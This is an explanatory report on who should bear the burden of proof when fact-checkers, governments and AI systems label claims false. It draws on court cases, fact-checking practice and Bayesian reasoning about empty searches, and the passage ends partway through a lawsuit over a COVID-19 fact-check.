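# Burden of Proof When AI Systems Judge Claims to Be False

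## What a burden of proof is, and what "false" can mean

A burden of proof is a rule about who must show what before somebody accepts or rejects a claim, and who loses if nobody shows enough. Courts have used such rules for centuries. Fact-checkers and social media platforms also declare claims false, usually without stating such a rule, and AI systems now do the same. AI assistants answer users who ask whether a rumour is true. Automated moderators are software that labels, demotes or removes posts without a person deciding each case. AI note writers draft corrections that appear beneath posts. In this report, the speaker is the person or organisation that made the claim, and the labeller is the person, institution or AI system that declares it false.

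### A claim about salt water

In early 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a list of "myth busters" about the new coronavirus. One entry was about whether regularly rinsing the nose with saline helps prevent infection. WHO answered "No" on the grounds that there was "no evidence" that rinsing had protected people. The trade magazine Healthcare Purchasing News had reprinted the answer by mid-February in *WHO International publishes some Mythbusters for Coronavirus*. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, also includes it in its copy of the list, *Myth busters*.

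A little evidence existed on a related question, whether rinsing prevents colds, and it leaned in favour. Ramalingam, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *A pilot, open labelled, randomised controlled trial of hypertonic saline nasal irrigation*, assigned 66 adults in Edinburgh with new colds either to rinse and gargle with salt water or to carry on as usual. The rinsers were ill for 1.9 fewer days. Among participants who lived with others, 31% of the rinsers reported that someone at home fell ill after them, compared with 66% of the comparison group. *Nasal Irrigations*, a 2025 clinical review, lists two older prevention trials, one in which 401 Czech children had fewer repeat illnesses and one in which 108 young Swedes on military service had fewer days with a runny or blocked nose.

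This is weak support. The Edinburgh trial had no placebo, and it mainly tested whether researchers could recruit enough people for a larger one. None of the trials involved the new virus, so they also hadn't shown that rinsing fails to keep it out.

If the speaker must prove the claim, a few small trials on other viruses are not enough, and a labeller who can choose only "true" or "false" writes "false". If the labeller must instead prove that rinsing does not prevent infection, the labeller has no trial to cite, and the claim stays unlabelled even though the evidence is the same. WHO's "No" makes sense only if the speaker has the burden of proof. A web page of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health was more emphatic, with "IT IS NOT TRUE" in capitals above the same explanation that there was no evidence.

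Later research did not support either answer. Yusuf, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Hypertonic saline nasal irrigation and gargling for suspected or confirmed COVID-19*, randomised 576 adults in Pakistan and found no benefit. Symptoms cleared in 3.6% of the salt-water group and 3.7% of the comparison group, which rinsed with tap water. But because the participants already had symptoms and both groups rinsed, the main result does not show whether rinsing prevents infection.

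### Burdens, presumptions and standards

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence or lose by default. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge, and the side that bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. A speaker who posts the salt-water claim with no source fails to meet the burden of production. One who cites the Edinburgh pilot has offered some evidence but may still not persuade anyone.

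*Schaffer* shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a case. Brian Schaffer's parents thought a Maryland school district's education plan for their son was inadequate. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise" and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side asking for relief.

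The justices added that very few cases end in such a balance. That may well be right for courts, where both sides have had months to gather evidence. A labeller who checks a rumour on its first day will find the evidence missing or balanced far more often, and the verdict then depends on which side has the burden of proof. The burden hardly matters when the evidence is strong. For example, WHO's list also included the statement that antibiotics do not work against viruses, which would be judged true whichever side had to prove it.

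The law ordinarily places the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs. This rule is harder to apply to public claims, because the speaker wants to change what readers believe, while the labeller wants to change how a post appears or whether it appears at all. Each can fairly describe the other as the one seeking a change.

A presumption is a fact that a court takes as given until someone produces evidence against it. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption moves the burden of production to the party it works against but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was. If that party produces no evidence, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved, as the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301* states. A platform could presume that official health guidance is accurate. A speaker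 who contradicted the guidance would then have to produce some evidence. A respectable clinical trial would meet that burden, but the platform would still have to decide which side has the burden of persuasion.

The standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. Anglo-American courts use three main standards: preponderance of the evidence (also called the balance of probabilities), which is usual in civil cases; clear and convincing evidence; and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is the criminal standard. Theorists who interpret these standards as probabilities put the first at anything above 0.5, the second at about 0.75 to 0.8, and the third at 0.9 to 0.95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) surveys these interpretations and illustrates the gap between the standards with the case of O.J. Simpson, who was acquitted of murder in criminal court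 but then lost a civil suit brought by the victim's family over the same killing.

In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court defended the lowest standard as the civil default because it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion." American courts apply a higher standard when a statute or the Constitution requires it, as in certain free-speech cases. They may also apply one when the government takes unusually coercive action against a person, such as taking away their citizenship.

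The numbers are disputed, and some judges decline even to define reasonable doubt. The philosopher Lewis Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024), notes that judges in surveys put the standard at roughly 90%, but that Larry Laudan, a critic of the criminal standard, once suggested about 65%. Other critics doubt that a high probability amounts to proof at all. In a well-known puzzle, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one stood aside. Any prisoner picked at random is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would refuse to convict on that figure alone. A few theorists dismiss this refusal as a bias. If the refusal is sound, it matters for automated moderation, because software that marks a post as false because most similar posts were false is relying on evidence about a group, and nobody has examined the claim itself.

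Probabilities can also hide where a verdict came from. Take some invented figures for the salt-water claim. A doctor starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that rinsing prevents infection, and judges that the results of the small trials were twice as likely if rinsing works as if it does not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds:

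prior odds 1:9 × likelihood ratio 2 = posterior odds 2:9, or a probability of about 0.18

The claim is still 82% likely to be false. That would justify a "false" label under the two lower standards, even though every piece of evidence the doctor looked at supported the claim. The label would rest entirely on the doctor's initial scepticism. That scepticism may have been reasonable, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, weak evidence for a claim is not strong evidence against it. A labeller who also carries a burden of production must present some evidence of falsity, and so could not label the claim "false" on this basis.

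### Five verdicts

Failing to prove a claim is different from proving its opposite. Ross gives the example of a climber who will go up a dangerous mountain only if the chance of a dry day is above 90%. A forecast below that threshold does not mean that rain is 90% likely. Similarly, a "not guilty" verdict is not a finding of innocence, and some legal systems recognize the difference. For several hundred years, Scottish courts had a third verdict, "not proven", which Scotland was planning to abolish when Ross wrote. Israeli judges can acquit a defendant "on the basis of doubt".

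Public labelling needs more room than that. The word "misinformation" commonly runs together five verdicts, which ask different things of the labeller.

| Verdict | What the labeller asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | The evidence shows that the claim is not so | "Antibiotics kill the coronavirus" |
| Misleading | The words may be accurate, but they leave a wrong impression | "A trial found that salt water halves infections at home", with no mention that this was a small trial on colds |
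| Unsupported | Nobody has offered or found adequate evidence, though the claim may still be true | "Rinsing the nose prevents COVID-19", in February 2020 |
| Contested | Competent experts disagree, or the evidence conflicts | "Salt water shortens a cold" |
| Outdated | The claim once fitted the evidence, and newer evidence has overtaken it | "There is no recommended medicine for COVID-19", which was accurate in early 2020 |

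Only a verdict of "false" requires proof that the claim is wrong. Calling a claim "unsupported" carries a lighter burden, but the labeller must still have searched properly and found too little evidence. Calling it "misleading" depends on a judgement about what readers will take away. Disputes over claims are often about method. For example, before the Edinburgh pilot, another trial had found that salt-water sprays neither eased symptoms nor shortened illness. Ramalingam and colleagues objected that it had enrolled people up to three weeks after they fell ill and that most of them had bacterial infections.

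Labellers move most easily from "unsupported" to "false", and sometimes they have good reason to. In the list that UNHCR copied, a heading states that mosquito bites "CANNOT" transmit the coronavirus, but the text beneath says only that no evidence "to date" suggests they could. The text then explains that the virus is respiratory and spreads mainly through droplets, which is a reason to doubt the mosquito claim. The salt-water entry gave no comparable reason. An absence of evidence carries more weight when background knowledge already counts against the claim, or when people have looked hard where evidence ought to be.

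### Actions and errors

A labeller's verdict can lead to several actions. The mildest is an answer in a chat, which one user reads. A context note adds information beside a post and leaves the reader to judge. A "false" label attaches the verdict itself to the post. Demotion means the platform shows the post to fewer people, and removal means it shows the post to nobody. An account penalty, such as a suspension, also affects everything else the speaker might want to publish. Any verdict can lead to any of these actions, so a platform that removes "misinformation" without saying which verdicts that term covers may be deleting unsupported claims along with false ones.

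Labellers can make two kinds of error. A wrong label is a verdict of "false" on a claim that is true or still open. By this definition, "false" was a wrong label for the salt-water claim in February 2020, and would remain one even if a later trial showed that rinsing is useless. A missed falsehood is a false claim that stays up without a label. Wrong labels are like convicting the innocent, and missed falsehoods are like acquitting the guilty. A stricter standard of proof reduces wrong labels but increases missed falsehoods. If the labeller's probabilities are well calibrated, so that stated confidence matches how often the verdicts are right, a threshold of 0.9 should keep wrong labels to at most one in ten of all labels. It puts no comparable limit on missed falsehoods, whose number depends on how many false claims fall just short of the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected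 total number of errors, so a labeller who sets it higher is treating wrong labels as the worse mistake. In one argument, the standard follows directly from how bad each kind of error is.

Abstention, which means declining to rule a claim true or false, has different consequences for an AI assistant and an automated moderator. Someone who asks an assistant about nasal rinsing wants an answer, and even a refusal is a reply. The assistant has room to report the Edinburgh trial along with its weaknesses, and the user can ask a follow-up question. The assistant's answer usually does no harm to the person who made the claim. A moderator acts on a post that nobody asked it to assess, has only a few actions to choose from, and affects the speaker and every reader at once. It can abstain by leaving the post alone. The contrast weakens with scale, because an assistant that gives a million users the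 same wrong answer has in effect published it.

### Five positions

People defend five main positions on where the burden of proof should lie. The first is that the speaker must prove the claim, and a labeller may reject any claim that lacks adequate evidence. The second is that the labeller must prove a claim false before calling it false. The third is that the standard of proof should rise with the harm a mistake would do, so that removing a post takes stronger evidence than adding a note to it. The fourth is that someone else should decide, either an official body with relevant expertise or a group of raters who usually disagree with one another but agree on this claim. The fifth is that a labeller should show readers the evidence without giving a verdict.

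## The case for making the speaker prove the claim

People who take the first position start from the rule of ordinary conversation that if you tell others something happened, you should be able to say how you know. The speaker chose to make the claim and is answerable for it. The speaker also knows what the claim rests on, whether a document, a witness or a hunch, and can explain those grounds far more easily than a stranger can reconstruct them. Defenders add that anyone can invent a claim in seconds, but refuting it may take days, so a labeller who had to disprove every claim would fall further behind with each new post.

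### PolitiFact and Harry Reid's source

The American fact-checking website PolitiFact has an official rule that people who make factual claims should be able to back them up. Its founder, Bill Adair (2013), wrote in *Principles of PolitiFact* that "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement."

Even with this rule, Adair promised that the site's staff would try to verify statements themselves. A writer researches the claim and recommends one of six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", which is for ridiculous falsehoods. A panel of at least three editors then decides. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* describes how the panel uses five principles, including the burden of proof, to accept the writer's rating or substitute another. Under a separate timing rule, the editors judge a statement on the information available when the speaker made it, so in principle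 a guess that later turned out to be right could still have earned a "False".

None of the six ratings means "unproven". "False" on this scale means that the statement is not accurate, so no rating fits when editors find only that a speaker has failed to support a claim. Other fact-checkers have avoided this problem by adding a rating for unproven claims. Voice of San Diego's *Fact Check*, for example, uses "Unfounded" for statements with insufficient evidence and "False" for statements that are not true.

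PolitiFact's best-known use of the rule came in 2012, when Mitt Romney was the presumptive Republican candidate for president. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader of the U.S. Senate, told the Huffington Post that an investor in Romney's old firm, Bain Capital, had told him Romney had paid no taxes for ten years. Reid refused to name the investor. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" in *Harry Reid says anonymous source told him Mitt Romney didn’t pay taxes* (Jacobson, 2012), concluding that under its guidelines Reid "has not proven his allegation."

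In the fact-check, three experts called the allegation "preposterous", "extremely unlikely" and "highly unlikely". Tax attorneys who spoke to the website Salon were just as dismissive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Dirty,’ ‘lying,’ ‘pants on fire’ Harry Reid still winning* (2012). The rating was therefore based on both Reid's failure to produce evidence and the experts' judgement that the claim was implausible, but only the second was evidence about Romney's taxes.

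Bloggers and Twitter users protested that PolitiFact could not prove Reid wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *Another fact checking fiasco* agreed, but said they were missing the point because the site had found no evidence for the claim and experts thought it very improbable. It also called PolitiFact's rating system flawed. Both criticisms seem fair, since the research showed that the claim was unsupported and very unlikely, but the scale labeled it a ridiculous falsehood.

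Reid tried to shift the burden of proof, saying "I don't think the burden should be on me," according to the Daily Herald's *Harry Reid's claims about Romney's taxes are highly suspect*. Romney had the tax returns and would not release them. Truthout's *The missing evidence in Romney's tax records* offered a legal argument for Reid's position. When a party controls evidence and refuses to produce it, a judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence would have hurt that party.

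This exposes a weakness in the argument from access. A speaker usually has the best access to his own grounds, but someone else may have far better access to the facts. Reid knew who his source was, if he had one, and Romney knew what he had paid. The missing-evidence presumption still helps Reid less than it appears to, because it works when an innocent person would be expected to hand over the evidence, and a candidate may keep tax returns private for many reasons besides having paid nothing. The presumption also applies to Reid, who withheld his source's name. If an unsupported accusation were enough to shift the burden, anybody could force a rival to publish private records by inventing a rumour about them.

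In 2015 Reid told an interviewer, "Of course he paid taxes" (The Washington Times, 2015). The experts had been right about the claim, but their success is little evidence for the burden rule, because they had relied on what they knew about wealthy people's taxes and would have reached the same view if Reid had never mentioned a source.

### Singapore's falsehoods law

Courts in Singapore have argued over who bears the burden of proof when a government minister labels a claim false. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), which took effect in October 2019, lets a minister order a correction notice on an online post that contains a false statement of fact, if the minister thinks the notice is in the public interest. The Act counts misleading statements as false. The speaker may leave the post up but must place the notice above it, and disobeying the order is a crime.

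A speaker who objects must first ask the minister to cancel the order and can then apply to the High Court. The court may set the order aside only if the speaker did not communicate the statement, if the statement is true or is not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. Parliament did not specify who must prove these grounds.

In the first case, the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, had published an article about "a rising proportion of Singapore PMETs getting retrenched", meaning that professionals, managers, executives and technicians were losing their jobs. In December 2019 the Minister for Manpower ordered corrections to the article and to two Facebook posts that linked to it. The party, which had until the following afternoon to comply, put up the notices and went to court.

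In *Singapore Democratic Party v Attorney-General* (2020), Justice Ang Cheng Hock of the Singapore High Court put the burden of proof on the minister. He reasoned that the constitution gives citizens a right to free speech, and that the minister was the one asking the court to restrict it. He added that the minister could use the machinery of state to gather evidence, while the speaker might be a private individual with few resources.

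The judge's most telling argument concerned cases in which neither side offers evidence. The government had relied on Singapore's Evidence Act, which defines a fact as "not proved" when it is neither proved nor disproved. It argued that if the party failed to prove its statement, the statement's truth was "not proved" and the party had to lose. The judge objected that the minister would then win a case without any evidence, purely because the minister had already decided to issue the order. That would tie the court to the decision under challenge, when it was supposed to hear the matter afresh.

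In his hypothetical example, someone writes that 10% of national servicemen suffer a serious injury during their service, and a minister orders a correction on the grounds that the real figure is far lower. That is the minister's reason, and the evidence for it would be the defence ministry's injury records. As he read the regulations, a minister had to give only the reason, so if the speaker carried the burden of proof, the minister could win in court without producing the records.

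The party had also asked for the criminal standard of proof. The judge applied the balance of probabilities instead, because a correction notice is not a punishment. The party lost even though the minister bore the burden of proof, because the judge found its claim false on the manpower ministry's figures.

Two weeks later another High Court judge disagreed with him. The Online Citizen, a news website, had reported allegations by Lawyers for Liberty, a Malaysian group, about executions in Singapore's Changi Prison. Citing an unnamed former prison officer, the group said that if the rope snapped during a hanging, officers had orders to kick the prisoner's neck until it broke. The website's editor emailed the Ministry of Home Affairs for comment on the day of publication, and the reply six days later was a correction order.

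In *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2020), Justice Belinda Ang Saw Ean of the Singapore High Court put the burden on the speaker. She relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which lets the court set an order aside if the statement "is a true statement of fact". She read this as something the speaker must establish. She also cited the common-law maxim that "he who asserts must prove", and observed that the speaker wanted to change the status quo by having the order removed. Ang Cheng Hock had taken the status quo to be the situation before the order, when the post carried no notice.

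In that case, the government's lawyers argued that if ministers had the burden, speakers could compel them to disprove "a panoply of bare assertions" and to disclose sensitive information in response to spurious claims. Belinda Ang added that online falsehoods are hard to correct because the people who read them are hard to find. She did not think her rule oppressive, because once a speaker produced some evidence of truth, the minister would have the evidential burden, which is the duty to answer with evidence.

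But the burden could not have changed the result, and the judge said she would have reached the same decision whichever side had it. The Online Citizen offered no evidence that the allegations were true and said repeatedly that it took no position on them. It argued that it had accurately reported what someone else had alleged. The prison service filed an affidavit stating that it used no such procedure and that no rope had ever broken during a hanging.

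The case also shows that the argument from access fits people who pass claims on badly. The editor of The Online Citizen had no special knowledge of Changi Prison, only a press statement and an unanswered email. Most people who share a rumour online are in his position or a worse one, and if asked for their grounds, they will usually offer only a link to somebody else's post.

The two rulings stood in conflict until the Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021), in which five judges sided with Belinda Ang and put the burden on the speaker. They gave three reasons:

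- The law presumes that officials act lawfully, so anyone who challenges an official decision must first offer some basis for doing so.
- The opposite rule would invite abuse. A person could spread a false allegation, lose before the minister, and then make the minister prove everything in court however frivolous the challenge.
- The regulations require the minister to state the basis for calling a statement false. The judges read this to include the grounds, such as the data or investigations relied on, so a speaker who objects can fairly be asked to explain what is wrong with them.

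The judges then made the burden light. The speaker needs only a "prima facie case of reasonable suspicion", which means some material that might, on further consideration, support an arguable case. A speaker who cannot show this loses at once. If the speaker can, the evidential burden shifts to the minister, and the court weighs everything on the balance of probabilities. The judges set a low threshold partly because they accepted that the minister has greater resources for finding out the truth.

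The party won part of its appeal. One of its Facebook posts had a graphic showing "Local PMET employment" going down. The minister had taken "local" to mean citizens and permanent residents, and official figures for the two groups combined showed employment rising. The Court of Appeal found that readers would have understood the word to mean citizens only. The party had therefore never made the statement that the minister called false. The judges set aside that half of the order almost 22 months after the minister issued it.

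The judges upheld the other corrections. The party had written of a rising "proportion" without saying what it was a proportion of, and the judges thought an appreciable number of readers would take this to mean a rising number. The ministry's data, which the party had not disputed, showed the number falling between 2015 and 2018. The Online Citizen lost entirely. On appeal, it no longer tried to show that the allegations were true, and the judges held that neutral reporting was no defence.

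The legal scholar Marcus Teo (2021), in *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law*, thought the court had struck a sensible balance. The speaker formally bears the burden, but it is low and filters out frivolous challenges. Teo gave more weight to the minister's duty to disclose reasons, because Singapore has no general right to government information and speakers would otherwise have to argue without knowing the basis for the minister's decision. Teo was less impressed by the court's view that a correction notice does not restrict free speech. The Act requires the notice to state that the claim is false, and it would not be enough to state that the government believes so.

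That objection matters because the notice appears before any court has looked at the claim. *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, a case summary on the Singapore Courts website, explains that a statement keeps its constitutional protection until a court finds it false. Yet the notice goes up within about a day of the order and stays up unless the speaker sues and wins. The litigation settled who must prove what in a challenge to a notice, but did not give the speaker a hearing before the notice appeared.

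Only some of the Court of Appeal's reasoning applies to other labellers. A fact-checking website or an automated moderator is not entitled to the presumption that officials act lawfully. The worry about frivolous challenges applies to a platform that receives millions of appeals. The third reason applies only if the labeller has published its grounds, because a bare "false information" label gives the speaker nothing to answer.

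### Advertisers and libel defendants

Advertising law puts a heavier burden on speakers. Under the U.S. Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement Regarding Advertising Substantiation* (1984), a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before it publishes the advertisement. If the advertisement mentions a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

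Even here the burden is divided. In *FTC v. QT, Inc.* (2006), a case about a bracelet sold for pain relief, a federal court in Illinois held that the sellers had to show what evidence they had relied on (the burden of production), and that the FTC then had to prove this evidence inadequate (the burden of persuasion).

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) goes further than the American rule, under which the offence is advertising without a reasonable basis and the FTC need not find that the claim is false. Article 12 requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims where appropriate. If the trader supplies too little evidence or none, the court or authority may "consider factual claims as inaccurate". PolitiFact's scale also treats unsupported claims as inaccurate.

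Both rules make sense for companies. A company that sells a pill chooses what to claim about it, profits from the claim, and can test the pill before advertising it. The same demand would be harsh on a patient who writes online that the pill gave her headaches, because she may be right but can't run a trial to prove it.

English defamation law puts the burden of proving a statement true on the speaker, and this applies to everyone, including patients. Under section 2 of the Defamation Act 2013, a person sued for libel has a defence if they show that the statement is "substantially true". The claimant must show serious harm to their reputation but does not have to show that the statement is false. If the evidence on truth is evenly balanced, this defence therefore fails. Other defences include publication in the public interest. American law largely reverses the burden when the statement concerns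 a public matter.

In the most famous English example, the speaker was also a labeller. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt had written that David Irving denied the Holocaust and distorted historical evidence. Irving sued her and her publisher, Penguin, in London. They had to prove that what she had written was substantially true, and in 2000 they succeeded, after expert historians had spent many months comparing Irving's books with his sources. "This claim is false" is itself a claim, so anyone who thinks speakers must prove their claims should, to be consistent, ask the labeller for grounds too.

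### What an empty search proves

A lack of proof can be evidence that a claim is false, though Reid's defenders were right that it does not prove the claim false. By Bayes' theorem, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the labeller would have been to find support if the claim were true.

Suppose a labeller initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then searches for support. If the claim is false, the search finds nothing 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, it finds a mistaken article or a forged document that appears to support the claim.

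Take first a claim that would leave plenty of traces, such as that a national parliament passed a major tax bill last month. If it were true, a search would find support 90% of the time and come back empty 10% of the time. After an empty search:

probability that the claim is true = (0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.09

Now take a fresh or obscure claim, such as that a small company dismissed its finance director this morning. Even if this were true, a search might find support only 20% of the time. After an empty search:

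probability that the claim is true = (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.45

The labeller found nothing in either case, but the claim is now about 91% likely to be false in the first case and about 55% likely in the second, barely more than before the search. A labeller who used the lowest legal standard, anything above 50%, would mark both claims "false" and would be wrong about the second kind almost half the time. With these starting figures, to be 90% certain that a claim is false from an empty search alone, the labeller would need a search that finds support for about 89% of true claims of that kind.

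Reid's allegation was an extreme case of the second sort. Tax returns are private, so a search for public evidence would probably have found nothing even if it had been true. The experts' opinions mattered because they lowered the starting probability that the allegation was true to well below one half.

The same arithmetic gives the best argument for asking the speaker. Suppose the labeller searches for evidence about the finance director, finds nothing, and then contacts the person who posted the claim. If the claim is true, the speaker produces good grounds 80% of the time, perhaps a copy of the dismissal letter. If it is false, the speaker produces something convincing only 2% of the time. Silence then lowers the probability that the claim is true from about 45% to about 14%. The silence is informative because the speaker has better access to the grounds. It would be much less informative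 if the speaker never saw the labeller's message, was protecting a source, or had only passed on someone else's claim.

PolitiFact did ask, and Reid's spokesman confirmed on 6 August that the senator was still relying on the anonymous investor. An AI system that checks a claim by searching the web normally gives its verdict without contacting the speaker, so it cannot treat the speaker's silence as a refusal to provide evidence. It can place a burden of production on the speaker only if it lets the speaker respond before it publishes a label, or at least treats a missing source as a reason to call the claim "unsupported" and nothing stronger.

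For an AI system, the weight of an empty search depends on what the search would have found if the claim were true. News of a national election result should be easy to find within hours. But the pages the system can read may never mention a village council's decision, an unpublished experiment or a private conversation, and they may also omit a well-documented event that only paywalled newspapers have covered. A model that answers from memory, without searching, has almost no chance of finding support for anything that happened after its training data ends.

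Running more searches on the finance director helps less than it seems to, because the searches are not independent. If nobody has yet written about the dismissal, ten searches will all come back empty for the same reason, and the system will have learned little more from the tenth than from the first. If the searches were independent and each had a 20% chance of finding support, ten empty results would lower the probability that the claim is true to about 12%, but their actual effect is smaller. The system would learn more by waiting a day and searching again.

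## The case for making the labeller prove falsity

People who take the second position argue that a verdict of "false" is itself a claim and needs its own evidence. A labeller who calls the unsourced post about the finance director "false" without evidence from the company is also making an unsupported claim.

The labeller is usually also the stronger party. Under Facebook's fact-checking programme in the early 2020s, a "False" rating pushed a post down people's feeds, and pages that collected several such ratings could lose the right to advertise. Speakers had no comparable power over the fact-checker. In Singapore, the first High Court judge to consider the falsehoods law cited the government's greater resources as one reason to put the burden on the minister. This argument is much stronger for platforms and governments than for a volunteer who writes corrections in her spare time.

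Defenders also argue that doubt should favour speech, because they regard a wrong label as a worse mistake than a missed falsehood. They worry that a wrong label will harm the person labelled and discourage people who see it from saying things that are true but hard to prove. American judges developed this argument in libel cases.

### Libel in the United States

The U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from a newspaper advertisement that supported the civil rights movement and got some facts wrong. L.B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel and won $500,000. Under Alabama law, the newspaper could defend itself by proving that the advertisement was true.

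The justices thought that this defence gave too little protection. Critics who correctly believe a statement is true may still doubt that a court will agree, or fear the cost of finding out. If they have to guarantee every fact, they will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and leave true things unsaid. The Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The official must prove this with "convincing clarity". Later cases called this standard clear and convincing proof and extended it to other public figures.

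That high standard applies to the publisher's state of mind. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt more fully with the burden of proving falsity in *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). Maurice Hepps was the main shareholder of a company that franchised a chain of beer and snack shops. Five articles in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* had linked him and the chain to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that damaging statements were false, so the newspaper had to prove them true. The trial judge thought this unconstitutional and told the jury that Hepps had to prove falsity, and the newspaper won. Pennsylvania's highest court ordered a new trial, but the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge by five votes to four.

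Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged in her majority opinion that some statements cannot be shown to be true or false, so whichever side has the burden of proof will lose some cases it deserved to win. Some victims of real falsehoods get nothing if the burden is on the person suing, and some publishers pay damages for telling the truth if it is on the publisher. Nobody can count the two kinds of mistake, because the burden matters only when the evidence is ambiguous. O'Connor concluded that the Constitution requires courts to tip the scales "in favor of protecting true speech" when a newspaper writes about a matter of public concern.

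Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the four dissenters that the Court knew more about these cases than it admitted. A private person suing a newspaper already had to prove that the newspaper was at fault, for example by being careless. The new rule would therefore help only careless or malicious publishers, whose unprovable statements are more likely than most to be false. Similarly, the posts that reach a labeller are not a random sample, because users or software have already flagged them as suspicious. If most posts of that kind turn out to be false, a labeller who gives each one the benefit of the doubt will miss many falsehoods. But a labeller who relied on that fact alone would be judging each post by the other posts in its group.

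Stevens also thought that the rule let a "character assassin" spread stories that nobody could check. Records disappear and witnesses die, and an honest person may have no way to disprove gossip. In the Hepps case, the one specific allegation depended on the conduct of a third man. The jury may have found this man suspicious, and Hepps said he knew little about him. The reporters had also used a state law to keep their sources secret. The majority accepted that this secrecy made Hepps's task harder but did not think it called for a different rule.

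Like Hepps, a labeller often has to disprove someone else's statement without first-hand knowledge of the facts. That makes the burden heavy. But Hepps could only win or lose his case, whereas a labeller who can't prove a claim false may still report that no evidence supports it.

The analogy with libel is also weaker because *Hepps* protects speakers from paying damages, while a label is more speech. The chilling argument applies easily to removals, demotions and lost income. But a note beneath a post takes nothing away from the speaker except perhaps some credibility, and the note's writer can also appeal to free speech. In the United States, *Hepps* also protects labellers, because a speaker who sues over a label has to prove the label false.

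### Manifest falsehoods in French elections

France set a stricter test for court orders in a December 2018 law, which lets a judge act against false claims online in the three months before a national election. A candidate, a party, the public prosecutor or anyone else with an interest may apply, and the judge has 48 hours to decide. The claim must be inaccurate or misleading and likely to distort the vote. It must also have been spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means, such as fake accounts.

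Members of parliament challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation. On 20 December 2018, the Council upheld this procedure but narrowed it. A judge may act only on allegations that can be objectively shown to be false, which excludes opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. Both the falsity and the risk to the vote must be manifest.

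Nobody can properly investigate a complicated accusation in two days, so the Council's test limits the judge to cases that need little investigation. This protects speakers well, but it doesn't cover falsehoods that take real work to disprove, which a careful liar would presumably choose.

An early case showed how high the threshold was. In May 2019 two Communist politicians asked a Paris court to order Twitter to take down a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, who had written that protesters attacked a hospital. Protesters had entered the hospital's grounds, but "attacked" considerably exaggerated what they did. The judge refused the request because the events, though exaggerated, had really happened.

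### When speakers sue over a label

If labellers had to prove falsity, a speaker who objected to a label could demand the proof in court. Several American speakers have tried this and failed.

John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted a video in September 2020 about that year's forest fires in California. He argued that bad policies were the biggest cause, though he accepted that a warmer climate had made things worse. Facebook put a "Missing Context" notice over the video. The notice linked to an article by Climate Feedback, a fact-checking website, which rated as misleading the claim that "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." Stossel objected that he had never said this. In 2021 Facebook put a "Partly False" label on a second video, which criticised environmental "alarmists". Stossel sued for defamation, claiming that his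 advertising income had fallen from about $10,000 a month to about $5,500.

In October 2022, Judge Virginia DeMarchi of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* She held that both labels expressed a "subjective judgment about the accuracy and reliability" of the videos, which the First Amendment protects as opinion. She found that a reviewer could reasonably take the first video to make the claim about forest management. She also relied on the linked articles, because readers could see the facts behind each verdict and Stossel had not shown that any of those facts were wrong.

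In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2022) saw the case as another example of how linking to sources can turn a statement into opinion that nobody can sue over. This gives labellers a good reason to publish their evidence. By the same logic, an AI note writer that links to its sources has a better defence than an AI assistant that answers "false" without citing any.

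Candace Owens, a conservative commentator, lost for a different reason. In March 2020 she wrote on Facebook that American officials were overstating deaths from COVID-19. The fact-checker Lead Stories labelled the post "Hoax Alert" and "False", and Facebook later suspended her advertising, citing repeated ratings of this kind. The trial judge, whose decision the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in *Owens v. Lead Stories, LLC* (2022), mainly examined whether Owens had given any reason to think the fact-check was wrong. She had cited an article by a British pathologist, but he was writing about how Britain counted deaths and stressed that countries count differently. The statements she quoted from two American health officials did not support her post either.

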